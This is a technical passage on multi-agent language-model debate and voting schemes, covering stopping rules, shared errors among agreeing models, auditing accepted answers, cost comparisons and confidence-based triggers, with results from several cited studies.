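Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, tested a scheme very close to the one described here, with at most two rounds. If all agents agree in the first round, the scheme stops. Otherwise, GPT-5-mini, acting as the judge, scores each argument from 0 to 40, the agents revise, and the judge scores the revised arguments. If the same answer has the highest average score both times, the scheme chooses it. If not, it uses the majority answer.

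With three copies of Phi-4, a small model, this rule reached 67.2% on MMLU, the best result among the rules tested. The judge was much stronger than the agents, so it may have supplied most of the gain. On a legal task, GPT-5-mini alone scored 83.4%, while three copies in debate scored at most 80.6% when the debate stopped at the first majority.

Bilgin and colleagues also propose stopping when the *entropy* of the votes is low. Entropy measures how widely the votes are spread, and the limit depends on the number of agents and possible answers. For five agents and four options, their formula gives a limit of 1.007 bits:

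| Vote | Entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | 0.72 | Stop |
| 3–2 | 0.97 | Stop |
| 3–1–1 | 1.37 | Continue |

This order is strange for a scheme meant to catch mistakes. The leading answer wins by one vote in a 3–2 split and by two in a 3–1–1 split, yet only the 3–2 split ends the debate. With seven agents on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, the rule had the highest accuracy of those tested, but each benchmark had only 100 questions. For small panels, the vote share or margin is easier to interpret.

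*Adaptive Coopetition* (Huang, Miin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines several limits. Three agents solve a maths problem, taking one step per round. The system stops when all the agents have a final answer after at least two rounds, or when a quorum agrees after more than five. After 20 rounds, it takes a majority vote. Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to allow enough debate while keeping the computation manageable, and left finding the best values for later. Since each round adds only one step of reasoning, 20 rounds are not comparable to 20 complete attempts at an answer.

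Removing one reasoner after each round without agreement limits the number of rounds. In *A Multi-Agent Perception-Action Alliance for Efficient Long Video Reasoning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three agents answer a question about a video. If they disagree, they rate one another's answers, and the system removes the agent with the lowest total score. The remaining agents look at new parts of the video and try again, so there can be at most three rounds. On EgoSchema, a set of 500 questions, the system finished 303 in the first round, 101 in the second and 96 in the third.

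Removing agents raised accuracy from 80.8% to 82.2% and cut the time from 60 seconds to 37, compared with the better of two versions that kept every agent. But only one agent remains in the third round, so agreement is automatic. About a fifth of the EgoSchema answers therefore rest on a single model's judgment after two disagreements, and a program using this rule should mark them as unresolved. Accepting a majority instead of requiring unanimity lowered accuracy slightly, to 81.4%, but cut the time to 26 seconds.

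Hu and colleagues stop their debates when the judges' performance becomes stable. After each round, they estimate the distribution of judge accuracy across a set of questions. They stop once the largest gap between successive cumulative distributions stays below 0.05 for two rounds. With this rule, debates ended after two to eight rounds instead of ten, and accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point.

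The method counts how many judges are right, so it needs an answer key and a batch of questions. It can help a builder choose a round limit in advance, but it can't be used to decide when to stop on a new question. Stable performance also isn't necessarily good. With Llama 3.1 8B on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench, the full debate scored 74.0%, compared with 81.8% for a simple vote.

### What to do at the limit

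When the rounds run out, the program can return the majority answer with a warning, decline to answer, or pass the question to a person. The best choice depends on how often the majority is right on questions that reach the limit, which is usually much less often than on questions overall.

In the basic example, three rounds leave 27 of 1,000 questions unresolved and 139 with a wrong answer. If the majority answer is right half the time on the unresolved questions, returning it adds about 13 right answers and 13 wrong ones. Returning the majority answer might suit a study aid, where the user can see the warning and check the answer. For a medical or financial decision, giving no answer is safer. In an example from Bollig and colleagues, two models discuss a diagnosis, and the program returns "unknown" if they still disagree at the round limit.

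If a person is available, the builder can also shorten the loop. Suppose a person resolves 95% of the remaining questions correctly:

| Round limit | Questions for the person | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 115 |
| 2 | 90 | 134.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 140 |

Going from one round to three saves 273 human checks but adds about 25 wrong answers, so stopping after one round requires about 11 extra checks for each error it avoids. With the mix of easy and hard questions described earlier, it requires about six. Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on the task, but handing over to a human early is often better than running many rounds when errors have serious consequences.

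The program should record why it stopped. The sequential test has three possible outcomes: the agents converged, the evidence showed that they had not, or the test reached the cap first. Its author recommends escalating the cases without a consensus and examining a sample of the capped ones for recurring faults. If many cases reach the cap, the evaluator's score may also be useless, as it was on MMLU.

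A useful warning includes the first-round vote as well as the final one, since agreement after discussion may reflect conformity.

### Step limits in software

Frameworks for building agents often have a recursion or step limit to stop a faulty program from looping forever. This limit serves a different purpose from a round limit chosen for accuracy. It also counts steps rather than rounds, and one round may include separate steps for answering, counting and evaluating. A run that reaches the step limit may end with an error and no answer.

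The builder should set the round limit first and make the step limit comfortably larger. A three-round loop with three steps per round needs nine steps, plus one for the fallback, so a step limit of eight would stop the program before it reached the third evaluation or the fallback.

Neither limit guarantees that the program will finish on time. Bollig and colleagues point out that a model call may never end, even when the number of rounds is limited. Every call therefore needs its own time limit, and the program can count a call that times out as a missing reply.

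## Finding errors on which the reasoners agree

The evaluator never checks an answer that passes the agreement threshold. If enough reasoners make the same mistake, the program accepts it, and neither a better evaluator nor extra rounds can help. To reduce these errors, a builder has to change which answers pass or check some of those that do.

### What shared mistakes do to the threshold

Take the earlier case of five independent reasoners, each right 80% of the time on two-option questions, with a threshold of four out of five. The program accepts 74.4% of answers, and 0.9% of those are wrong. Now suppose that one question in ten contains a trap that leads all five reasoners to the same wrong answer, and that they do as well as before on the rest:

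```
accepted            = 0.9 × 0.7440 + 0.1 = 0.7696
accepted and wrong  = 0.9 × 0.0067 + 0.1 = 0.1060
accepted error rate = 0.1060 / 0.7696    = 13.8%
```

The traps also lower each reasoner's average accuracy to 72%, but that isn't the main cause of the accepted errors. If the reasoners did well enough on the ordinary questions to keep their average at 80%, the accepted error rate would still be 11.0%.

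Requiring unanimity doesn't catch the traps, because the votes on them are already unanimous:

| | No traps, 4 of 5 | Traps, 4 of 5 | Traps, 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sent to the evaluator | 25.6% | 23.0% | 60.5% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 0.9% | 13.8% | 25.4% |
| Total error with a perfect evaluator | 0.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% |

The stricter threshold mostly removes right answers from the accepted group, so wrong answers make up a larger share of it. Evaluator calls more than double, but total error falls by only 0.6 points. Monitoring the trigger rate would not reveal the traps, since they lower it slightly.

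### How often it happens

Unanimous mistakes are rare on easy questions and common on hard ones. In the ESV experiment, 2.0% of unanimous answers were wrong on GSM8K and 46.2% on JEEBench. Two other studies give comparable figures:

| Study | Reasoners | Agreement | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | Nine different models | All nine | 9.1% |
| *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, graduate-level science | GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | At least 80% | 28% |
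| Same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | At least 80% | 20% |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.7 | At least 80% | 36% |

Kohli's nine judges were wrong in 29 of their 319 unanimous verdicts, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The Claude figures come from a test of only 48 questions. Some of the science questions appear to have faulty answer keys, so the true error rates may be somewhat lower.

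Many of these mistakes recur when different people write the prompts. In the science test, 53 people from a graduate course wrote their own prompts for overlapping sets of questions. On 28% of the questions given to GPT-4.1, everyone who ran the question got a confident wrong answer. Models from different companies also share some mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance.

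More votes from the same model don't correct the errors on which its solutions agree. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) drew 24 solutions per question from three small models and grouped them by final answer. Increasing the sample from 24 to 56 on GSM8K left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 0.15 and 0.38 points. On MATH-500, in about 70% of the cases where the majority was wrong, the right answer was not among the five most common answers, so choosing another of those five could not have corrected the error.

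Asking the model to review its own work didn't help either. Cai and colleagues found that broad self-review lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.1% in the more reliable of two sets of runs.

Adding models from more companies has a limit too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports that all 67 of its models failed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%). The models may have given different wrong answers, but no vote among them could have produced the right one.

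### Shared errors in peer review

Shared mistakes are harder to detect when the task has no short answer to count. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did, but the eight models together were only as useful for scoring as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as humans' errors, and their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

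Later stages of review didn't correct the shared errors. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that nine models making the final accept-or-reject decision all disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions after reading model-written reviews, and on 5.8% after reading human ones. This suggests that a decision-maker can repeat mistakes in the material it reads. However, the conference's decision isn't always right, and the count of missed weaknesses leaves out valid concerns that only the models raised.

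### Why models make the same mistake

Several causes can produce the same unanimous vote:

- **A bias towards one kind of answer.** When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of the pairs.
- **The position of an option.** *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* shuffled the options in 48 science questions. GPT-4.1 mini's majority chose the same content in every order for only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's for 56%.
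- **A familiar question.** *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared a classic puzzle with a disguised version that had the same logical structure. Groups using a model's reasoning mode agreed strongly on both, but on the disguised version near-total agreement was mostly wrong. Agreement on the classic version may have come from remembering its solution.
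- **Difficulty.** Some questions are simply hard for every model.

Researchers disagree about how much item difficulty explains models' shared errors. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reports a median chance-corrected agreement score of 0.50 between models across 27,842 test items. The median correlation was about zero after adjustment for item difficulty. By contrast, Kohli attributed only 6.8% of his panel's shortfall from independent voting to difficulty.

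Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among human annotators, while Zinner used an item-response model, a statistical method that infers difficulty from the test results. If a misconception causes most models to miss a question, Zinner's method will rate the question as difficult. The program accepts a wrong answer whatever the cause, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Shuffling the options can expose a position bias but won't supply missing knowledge.

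### Agreement by copying

Agents that read one another's conclusions can also agree without checking any evidence. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents made recommendations after seeing what others had recommended. Every model tested moved away from the choices it made independently. Models without a reasoning mode moved 2.4 to 3.2 times as far as reasoning models. The shift was several times larger than in an earlier experiment with people choosing music, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

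Answering separately prevents copying, but it doesn't always reduce agreement much. In the puzzle experiment, hiding the other agents' answers greatly reduced agreement in a model's ordinary chat mode. In reasoning mode it had little effect, because the agents reached the same answer on their own.

Once a wrong answer has spread, someone has to check the source. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) studies groups with 16 stored answers, 14 of them wrong at the start. In an ordinary update, a model sees three earlier reports but not the original record. In a verification step, a program copies the correct value from the record. If each check picks one of *N* stored answers at random, *K* checks reduce the wrong share by a factor of about e^(−K/N). Getting from 14 in 16 down to half therefore takes:

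```
K = N × log(7/4) = 16 × 0.56 ≈ 9 checks
```

Asking more agents to reconcile the reports mostly spreads the mistake until fewer than half of the reports are wrong. After that, further copying is more likely to spread the right answer.

### Auditing accepted answers

The only direct way to learn the accepted error rate is to check a random sample of accepted answers. Suppose an auditor checks 200 of them and finds 6 errors. The estimate is 3.0%, but a sample of this size leaves a wide margin. The exact 95% interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, comes from two calculations:

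```
lower end: the rate at which 6 or more errors have a 2.5% chance = 1.1%
upper end: the rate at which 6 or fewer errors have a 2.5% chance = 6.4%
```

If the program accepts 10,000 answers a month, probably between 110 and 640 of them are wrong. That is an error rate of 1.1% to 6.4%, so a builder who has promised a rate below 1% should change the scheme before paying for a larger audit.

Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes at least 299 audited answers, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. That is enough only if every answer is right:

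| Errors found | Answers needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

At a little over two minutes per answer, 299 checks take about 12 hours. But a scheme that meets the target can still fail an audit this small. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 has a 78% chance of containing at least one error. For the scheme to have an 80% chance of passing at that rate, the audit needs about 1,900 answers.

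The builder should fix the sample size in advance. Adding answers until the result looks good makes a false assurance more likely.

Auditors make mistakes as well. If they catch a fraction *s* of wrong answers and wrongly flag a fraction *f* of right ones, then:

```
share flagged = error rate × s + (1 − error rate) × f
```

Auditors can flag about 3% of answers at different true error rates. The true rate could be 4.3% if they catch 70% of errors and raise no false alarms, or only 1% if they catch every error but wrongly flag 2% of right answers. It is therefore worth having a second person check the flagged answers. Auditors should also work out their own answer before seeing the panel's.

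After the first audit, a small daily sample can show when the error rate has changed. If a new kind of question makes 3% of accepted answers wrong, checking 20 answers a day has a 99% chance of finding at least one error within a week. Random auditing is much less useful for removing errors, because auditing 2% of accepted answers finds only about 2% of the mistakes.

### Looking where errors are likely

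Targeted review finds more errors than random review for the same effort. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on models' internal activations to rank, by risk of error, claims that two models had both accepted. In the riskiest tenth, 31% to 48% of claims were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random sample. The method needs labelled examples and access to the models' internals, and it performed much worse on unfamiliar datasets.

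Cai and colleagues also trained a network to rank answers by risk. In the safer half, 98.8% of answers were correct, against 94.2% overall, so the riskier half contained about nine-tenths of the errors. The ranking included questions with split votes, so the network may do worse on answers that have already passed a threshold.

A builder should keep targeted and random reviews separate. The error rate in a targeted sample is a poor estimate of the rate among all accepted answers, and a targeted search can miss a new kind of mistake that a random sample would eventually include.

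### Using a different model

The following table shows what three changes would do in the example with traps:

| Change | Accepted answers that are wrong | Questions sent to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| Replace one reasoner with a different model | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| Replace one and require its agreement | 8.5% | 35.5% |
| Test every accepted answer | 1.6% | 32.6% |

The different model is equally accurate on ordinary questions but avoids half of the traps. Adding its vote changes nothing, because the other four reasoners meet the threshold without it. If the program also requires that model's agreement, the evaluator checks half of the trap questions, but also more questions that the panel answered correctly.

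A model from a different family is a reasonable candidate for such a reasoner. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product labels, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Adding a new prompt for an existing model helped less than adding a model from a new family. However, Wei and colleagues tried six remedies on their reviewers, including more varied models and instructions against conformity, and none both restored independent judgment and improved the scores.

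Variety helps more when the program collects objections instead of taking a vote. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper, so a checklist of what an answer must contain might catch mistakes that every model overlooks. The study didn't count false alarms, which a scheme that investigates every objection would also have to check.

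### Different sources and different wording

If every reasoner reads the same faulty document, they may all repeat its error. Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, gave eight model services damaged records to repair, using either the same damaged version for all eight or a separately drawn version for each. The average failure rate was almost the same in both conditions (59.9% and 59.2%), but all eight services failed on 7.0% of items with the shared version and 4.6% with separate ones.

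This is weak evidence, because the records were artificial and the study didn't meet its own criteria for confirmation. Zinner's earlier study also compared varying the evidence with switching to another model service, and varying the evidence did worse both times. Separate searches make most sense when the likely error is in the source, and they require an extra search for every reasoner.

Rewording the question or reordering its options takes less compute. For multiple-choice questions, the program can give each reasoner the options in a different order and convert the letters back before counting. This adds no model calls, and if the reasoners tend to pick the option in a particular position, their votes will split. For other questions, the program can send a reworded copy to a second set of reasoners, but this doubles the number of calls. The rewording must preserve the answer, so it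 needs checking too.

Another option is to ask about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" has made at least one mistake, which can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to find a minimum rate of shared error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, while the minimum rate provable from contradictions alone was 2% to 11%. In the remaining errors, the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were as consistent as correct ones and the method could not detect the mistake.

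### Tests and high-stakes answers

A test or proof checker can reject a unanimous answer without relying on another opinion. The last row of the table shows the effect of a hypothetical test that catches 90% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. This test cuts the error rate among accepted answers from 13.8% to 1.6%, and the evaluator handles the answers that fail. A real test may be less accurate. If the same model writes both the program and its tests, one misreading of the task can affect both, so the tests should come from the original requirements.

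Where no such test exists, the program can send every high-stakes question to the evaluator regardless of the vote. If 5% of the questions in the example are high-stakes, this raises the trigger rate from 23.0% to 26.9%. The builder should define "high-stakes" by the consequences of a mistake, so that the term covers questions about, for example, a payment above a set amount or a change to a patient's medicine. The definition should not depend on the reasoners' confidence, since they may all be confidently wrong.

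As with split votes, the evaluator's choice should replace the panel's only if the evaluator is right more often. An evaluator that is right on 95% of accepted answers would beat the panel's accuracy with the traps (86.2%) but fall short of its accuracy without them (99.1%). The builder can find out which case applies by running an audit. Until the audit is done, a high-stakes answer on which the panel and the evaluator disagree should go to a person who can consult the original evidence.

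## Weighing the cost against simpler methods

In each round, the program pays for all the reasoners, and for the evaluator only when the vote falls short of the threshold. The average cost per question is therefore:

```
cost = N × r + t × e
```

*N* is the number of reasoners, *r* the cost of one reasoner call, *t* the trigger rate and *e* the cost of one evaluator check. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for a system that starts with one answer and consults other agents only if that answer looks uncertain. If the program runs several rounds, the cost rises roughly in proportion to the average number of rounds.

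In the earlier example, five independent reasoners are each right 80% of the time on two-option questions, and the evaluator checks the answer when fewer than four agree. This happens on 25.6% of questions. If a check uses as much compute as four reasoner calls, the average question uses the equivalent of 5 + 0.256 × 4, or about 6.0 calls. Checking every question would use 9, so the threshold saves a third of the compute.

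Asking the evaluator model to answer the question by itself might be cheaper still. If answering costs it as much as checking, that is 4 units. The scheme costs less than the evaluator alone only if:

```
e > N × r / (1 − t)
```

In this example, a check has to cost more than 6.7 reasoner calls for the method to save money. On harder questions with a trigger rate of 60%, it has to cost more than 12.5 calls. For the same reason, agreement-based cascading saved little money when its large and small models were close in price.

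### Money, tokens and waiting time

A method can compare well with others in one unit of cost and badly in another. Providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, and more for large models than for small ones. An evaluator takes the reasoners' solutions as input, so it can use many input tokens even if its verdict is one word. Token counts alone, such as the 44% to 100% that ESV added, therefore aren't enough to calculate the price.

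Waiting time follows a different formula, because the reasoners can run at the same time but the evaluator can't start until they finish:

```
average wait = slowest reasoner + t × evaluator's time
```

Suppose the slowest reasoner takes 15 seconds and the evaluator takes 20. With a trigger rate of 25.6%, about three-quarters of users wait 15 seconds and the rest wait 35, for an average of about 20. A builder with a time limit should look at the slow cases as well as the average.

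### Stopping once the result is settled

If nine reasoners vote and the first five agree, the other four can't change the winner. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS* (short for Efficient Majority-then-Stopping), use this to avoid unnecessary calls. Their program stops when:

```
leader's votes > runner-up's votes + votes still to come
```

A 5–1 vote meets this condition with three votes left, since the runner-up can reach only four. EMS calls five models at once and adds the others one at a time if the result is still undecided. It starts with the models that have most often agreed with the final answer on similar past questions.

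Liu and colleagues tested EMS with nine models on five benchmarks:

| Method | Models called | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine vote | 9.00 | 7,381 | 87.0% |
| Five random models vote | 5.00 | 4,065 | 85.6% |
| Stop early, random order | 6.32 | 5,121 | 87.0% |
| Stop early, EMS order | 5.84 | 4,123 | 87.0% |

EMS used 44% fewer tokens than the full vote. Stopping early with a random order gave about 70% of that saving, so a builder can start with the simpler version. The saving also depends on how difficult the questions are. The first five votes settled 90.1% of questions in GSM8K but only 33.3% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

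In an analysis of two benchmarks, the paper reports eight questions on which early stopping gave a wrong answer that the full vote would have corrected. The stopping rule makes this impossible if both methods count the same answers, so perhaps some models answered differently in different runs.

On a set of algebra problems, EMS took 14.2 seconds per question, compared with 26.3 for nine models running in parallel, because it often didn't have to wait for the slowest model. A program could be at least as quick by starting all nine and cancelling the remaining calls once the result is settled, but its user would still pay for the unfinished answers.

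EMS only has to determine which answer will win, whereas the scheme also has to determine whether that answer will reach the threshold. With five reasoners and a threshold of four, the program can make four calls and add the fifth only if an answer has exactly three votes. In the running example, the fifth call is needed 43.5% of the time, so the average falls from 5 calls to 4.44 without changing any decision to accept or check.

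### Stopping at a lead of k votes

A program can save more if it is willing to stop before the result of a full vote is certain. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep sampling until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. With two possible answers and independent votes that are each right with probability *p*, this gives:

```
accuracy      = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
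average votes = k × (2 × accuracy − 1) / (2p − 1)
```

The second line is a standard result for the gambler's ruin problem, which asks how long a series of bets lasts before one player runs out of money. For reasoners that are right 80% of the time:

| Lead required | Accuracy | Average votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 6.6 |

A fixed panel of five is right 94.2% of the time, and the smallest fixed panel that beats 98.5% has 11 members. The rule is more efficient because it often stops at 3–0 and uses the extra votes when the vote is close.

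Meyerson and colleagues applied this rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, asked for one move at a time, voted on each move, discarded replies with warning signs such as a wrong format, and finished without an error. If each vote were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, requiring a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four would give 99%.

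Such results require the right move to be the most likely reply at every step. On a question where *p* is 0.4, a lead of three takes 8.1 votes on average and selects the wrong answer 77% of the time. A long vote is a sign of trouble, so the scheme should set a maximum number of votes and call the evaluator when it runs out. These are the results for the running example, with an evaluator that costs four reasoner calls:

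| Rule | Reasoner calls | Trigger rate | Accepted error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five votes at once, four must agree | 5.00 | 25.6% | 0.9% | 6.0 |
| Same rule, fifth vote only if needed | 4.44 | 25.6% | 0.9% | 5.5 |
| Lead of three, at most five votes | 3.96 | 23.0% | 1.5% | 4.9 |
| Lead of three, at most seven votes | 4.42 | 11.1% | 1.5% | 4.9 |

The last two rules cost the same here. With a more expensive evaluator, the seven-vote limit is better because it triggers half as many checks. The five-vote limit is quicker, since votes taken one after another add to the wait.

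### When the reasoners' accuracy is unknown

A lead of three means the same thing on every question only if the reasoners are equally accurate on all of them. A 2023 rule, which *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes and reuses, doesn't assume a value for *p*. It compares the two leading answers, treating every possible split between them as equally likely at the start. After each vote, it calculates the probability that the leader would keep its majority if sampling continued forever, and stops when that probability is high enough. At a 95% level, it stops at 4–0, 6–1 or 8–2. The required lead grows because dissenting votes suggest the question is close.

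Testing after every vote raises the chance that a lead will look convincing by luck. *CITE* (2026) offers a test that limits this risk for an answer chosen in advance, however long sampling continues. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed budget and lets the program decline a question if the budget looks too small to identify the most common answer. The version with proven error limits needs too many samples to be practical for language models, so the experiments used a version without them. On GSM8K, that version drew 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight but declined 18.8% of the questions. If those questions went to an evaluator that used four calls each, the saving would fall from about 1.8 calls per question to about 1.0.

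None of these rules can establish whether the most common answer is right. They also need many samples when two answers are nearly equally common. According to earlier work summarised in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two answers' frequencies for voting, but only with the inverse of the gap for selection by a verifier. If the gap halves, voting therefore needs about four times as many samples and a verifier about twice as many. This is a good reason to send a close vote to the evaluator instead of drawing more samples.

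### Using one answer's confidence as the trigger

The program can skip voting when a single answer looks reliable. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) averages these probabilities to get a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the paper's system, DOWN, returns the answer after one call. Otherwise, two more agents answer, all three read one another's answers and confidence scores, and each revises its answer before a vote or a judge decides the final one.

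These are the results with a final vote on 756 questions from MuSR, the benchmark that includes murder mysteries (accuracy in %):

| Model | One answer | Vote of nine | Debate on every question, 6 calls | DOWN | DOWN's average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.5 | 1.50 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.1 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 53.7 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.8 | 55.9 | 57.3 | 57.1 | 1.80 |
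| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 59.4 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.3 | 58.2 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 1.02 |

DOWN roughly matched or beat full debate with less than a third of the calls, but selective debate can't explain all of DOWN's gains. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.02 calls per question, so it debated only about three questions, yet its score rose by the equivalent of 11 questions. A difference in prompts might account for the rest. The vote of nine may also be a weak baseline, because Eo and colleagues report turning off the randomness in the models' output, and a vote among near-identical samples adds little.

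Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, object that DOWN's threshold has to be tuned on labelled data from the test task. They also found that raw confidence is a poor guide, since wrong answers often score as high as right ones. Their own measurements show how much a better trigger could gain. They compared a single answer with debate on every question:

| Benchmark | Fixed by debate | Broken by debate | Tokens, one answer | Tokens, debate |
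|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 11.9% | 6.6% | 653 | 4,034 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 6.9% | 4.2% | 764 | 3,348 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 19.1% | 14.0% | 618 | 3,446 |

On GSM8K, debate raised accuracy from 71.3% to 76.4%. A perfect trigger, which started a debate only where it would fix a mistake, would have raised accuracy to 90.4%.

iMAD asks one agent to answer, argue against its own answer, and give a confidence score for each side. A small neural network then uses 41 features of the text, such as hedging words and readability, to decide whether to start a debate. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets and tested it on six others. In the best cases, it used 92% fewer tokens than other methods and improved accuracy by 13.5%. The training labels record only whether the first answer was right, so the network has to learn indirectly which mistakes a debate can fix.

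### Debating 14% of the cases

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) describes a trigger that improves accuracy and lowers cost. The task was to decide whether one statement in a student essay supports, attacks or is unrelated to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the probability of each label. Two agents then argued for the two most likely labels over four turns, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose between them.

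| | Debate every pair | Debate if confidence is 0.70 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs debated | 2,407 | 332 (14%) |
| Labels improved | 249 | 84 |
| Labels made worse | 236 | 48 |
| Net improvement | 13 | 36 |
| Debate and judge calls per net improvement | 926 | 46 |

Debate did the most harm when the first model was already confident. When that model's top label led the next by more than 0.8, 62% of the 49 changes were for the worse.

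The method was also very sensitive to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 increased the share of debated pairs from 14% to 48%, and the main accuracy score fell from 0.585 to 0.571 (macro F1, which weights the three labels equally). The first model may often have output the same round confidence value, in which case a small change in the threshold would move hundreds of pairs at once.

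Selective debate has only a small advantage over simpler methods. It scored 0.585, against 0.578 for Gemini 2.5 Pro by itself, and Baba and Chudziak did not test whether the difference is statistically significant. They also chose the threshold using the test data. On a score that gives common labels more weight, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a chain-of-thought prompt did better than selective debate (0.684 against 0.672).

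### Confidence compared with a vote

| Signal | Extra cost before the trigger | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | Four more calls | Answers the program can match | Shared mistakes look like agreement |
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Access to the probabilities | Models can be confidently wrong |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Only a prompt | Scores can cluster at a few values |
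| Trained classifier | A longer first answer | Labelled training examples | May fail on unfamiliar tasks |

How the program calculates confidence also matters. An average over 100 tokens barely changes when the model is unsure of one of them. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the one that states the answer has 0.30, the average is still 0.98. Yoa and colleagues instead look for the least certain token in the final answer. Their system used only about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

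If both signals lead to equally accurate answers, the choice depends on how much a check costs. The vote's four extra reasoner calls are worthwhile only if the vote lowers the trigger rate by more than 4 ÷ *e*, where *e* is the cost of a check in reasoner calls. If a human check costs as much as 200 calls, the rate must fall by more than two percentage points. If a check costs as much as four calls, no reduction is enough, because checking a single answer every time costs the equivalent of 5 calls and the vote-based scheme costs 6.

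A vote also gives the evaluator several candidates to compare. A program can use both confidence and agreement by accepting a confident first answer, taking a vote when confidence is low, and calling the evaluator only if the vote is split. Checking whether the first step accepts too many wrong answers requires labelled questions.

### Four baselines for a fair test

A scheme with an evaluator should have to beat these simpler methods:

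- **The evaluator answering alone.** If it is as accurate as the whole scheme and costs less, the reasoners are unnecessary.
- **More samples at equal cost.** If the money spent on checks buys the same improvement as extra votes, the evaluator is unnecessary.
- **One model with an equal thinking budget.** A reasoning model can use the tokens for one long attempt instead of several short ones.
- **Always checking.** This shows how many errors the threshold lets through in exchange for the saving.

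The idealised reasoners show how easily a baseline can win. Suppose the evaluator costs 4 units, is right 95% of the time and always has the final say on the questions it receives:

| Method | Cost | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 4.0 | 5.0% |
| Vote until one answer leads by three | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Five reasoners, evaluator decides 3–2 splits | 6.0 | 2.0% |
| Five reasoners, evaluator decides every question | 9.0 | 5.0% |

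Extra votes work better than an evaluator here because the reasoners are independent. With real models, extra votes soon stop helping, and a good evaluator can do better. Either method could work better on a new task, so the builder has to test both.

### One model with the same thinking budget

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (April 2026), Tran and Kiela compared single models with five kinds of multi-agent system on questions that require combining several facts. Each method had the same maximum number of *thinking tokens*, the tokens used for intermediate reasoning. Of the five, the "ensemble" is closest to the scheme described here. Several workers answer separately, each with an equal share of the tokens, and a judge picks the best answer.

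These are average accuracies (in %) over four models and two benchmarks:

| Thinking tokens | Single model | Debate | Ensemble with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
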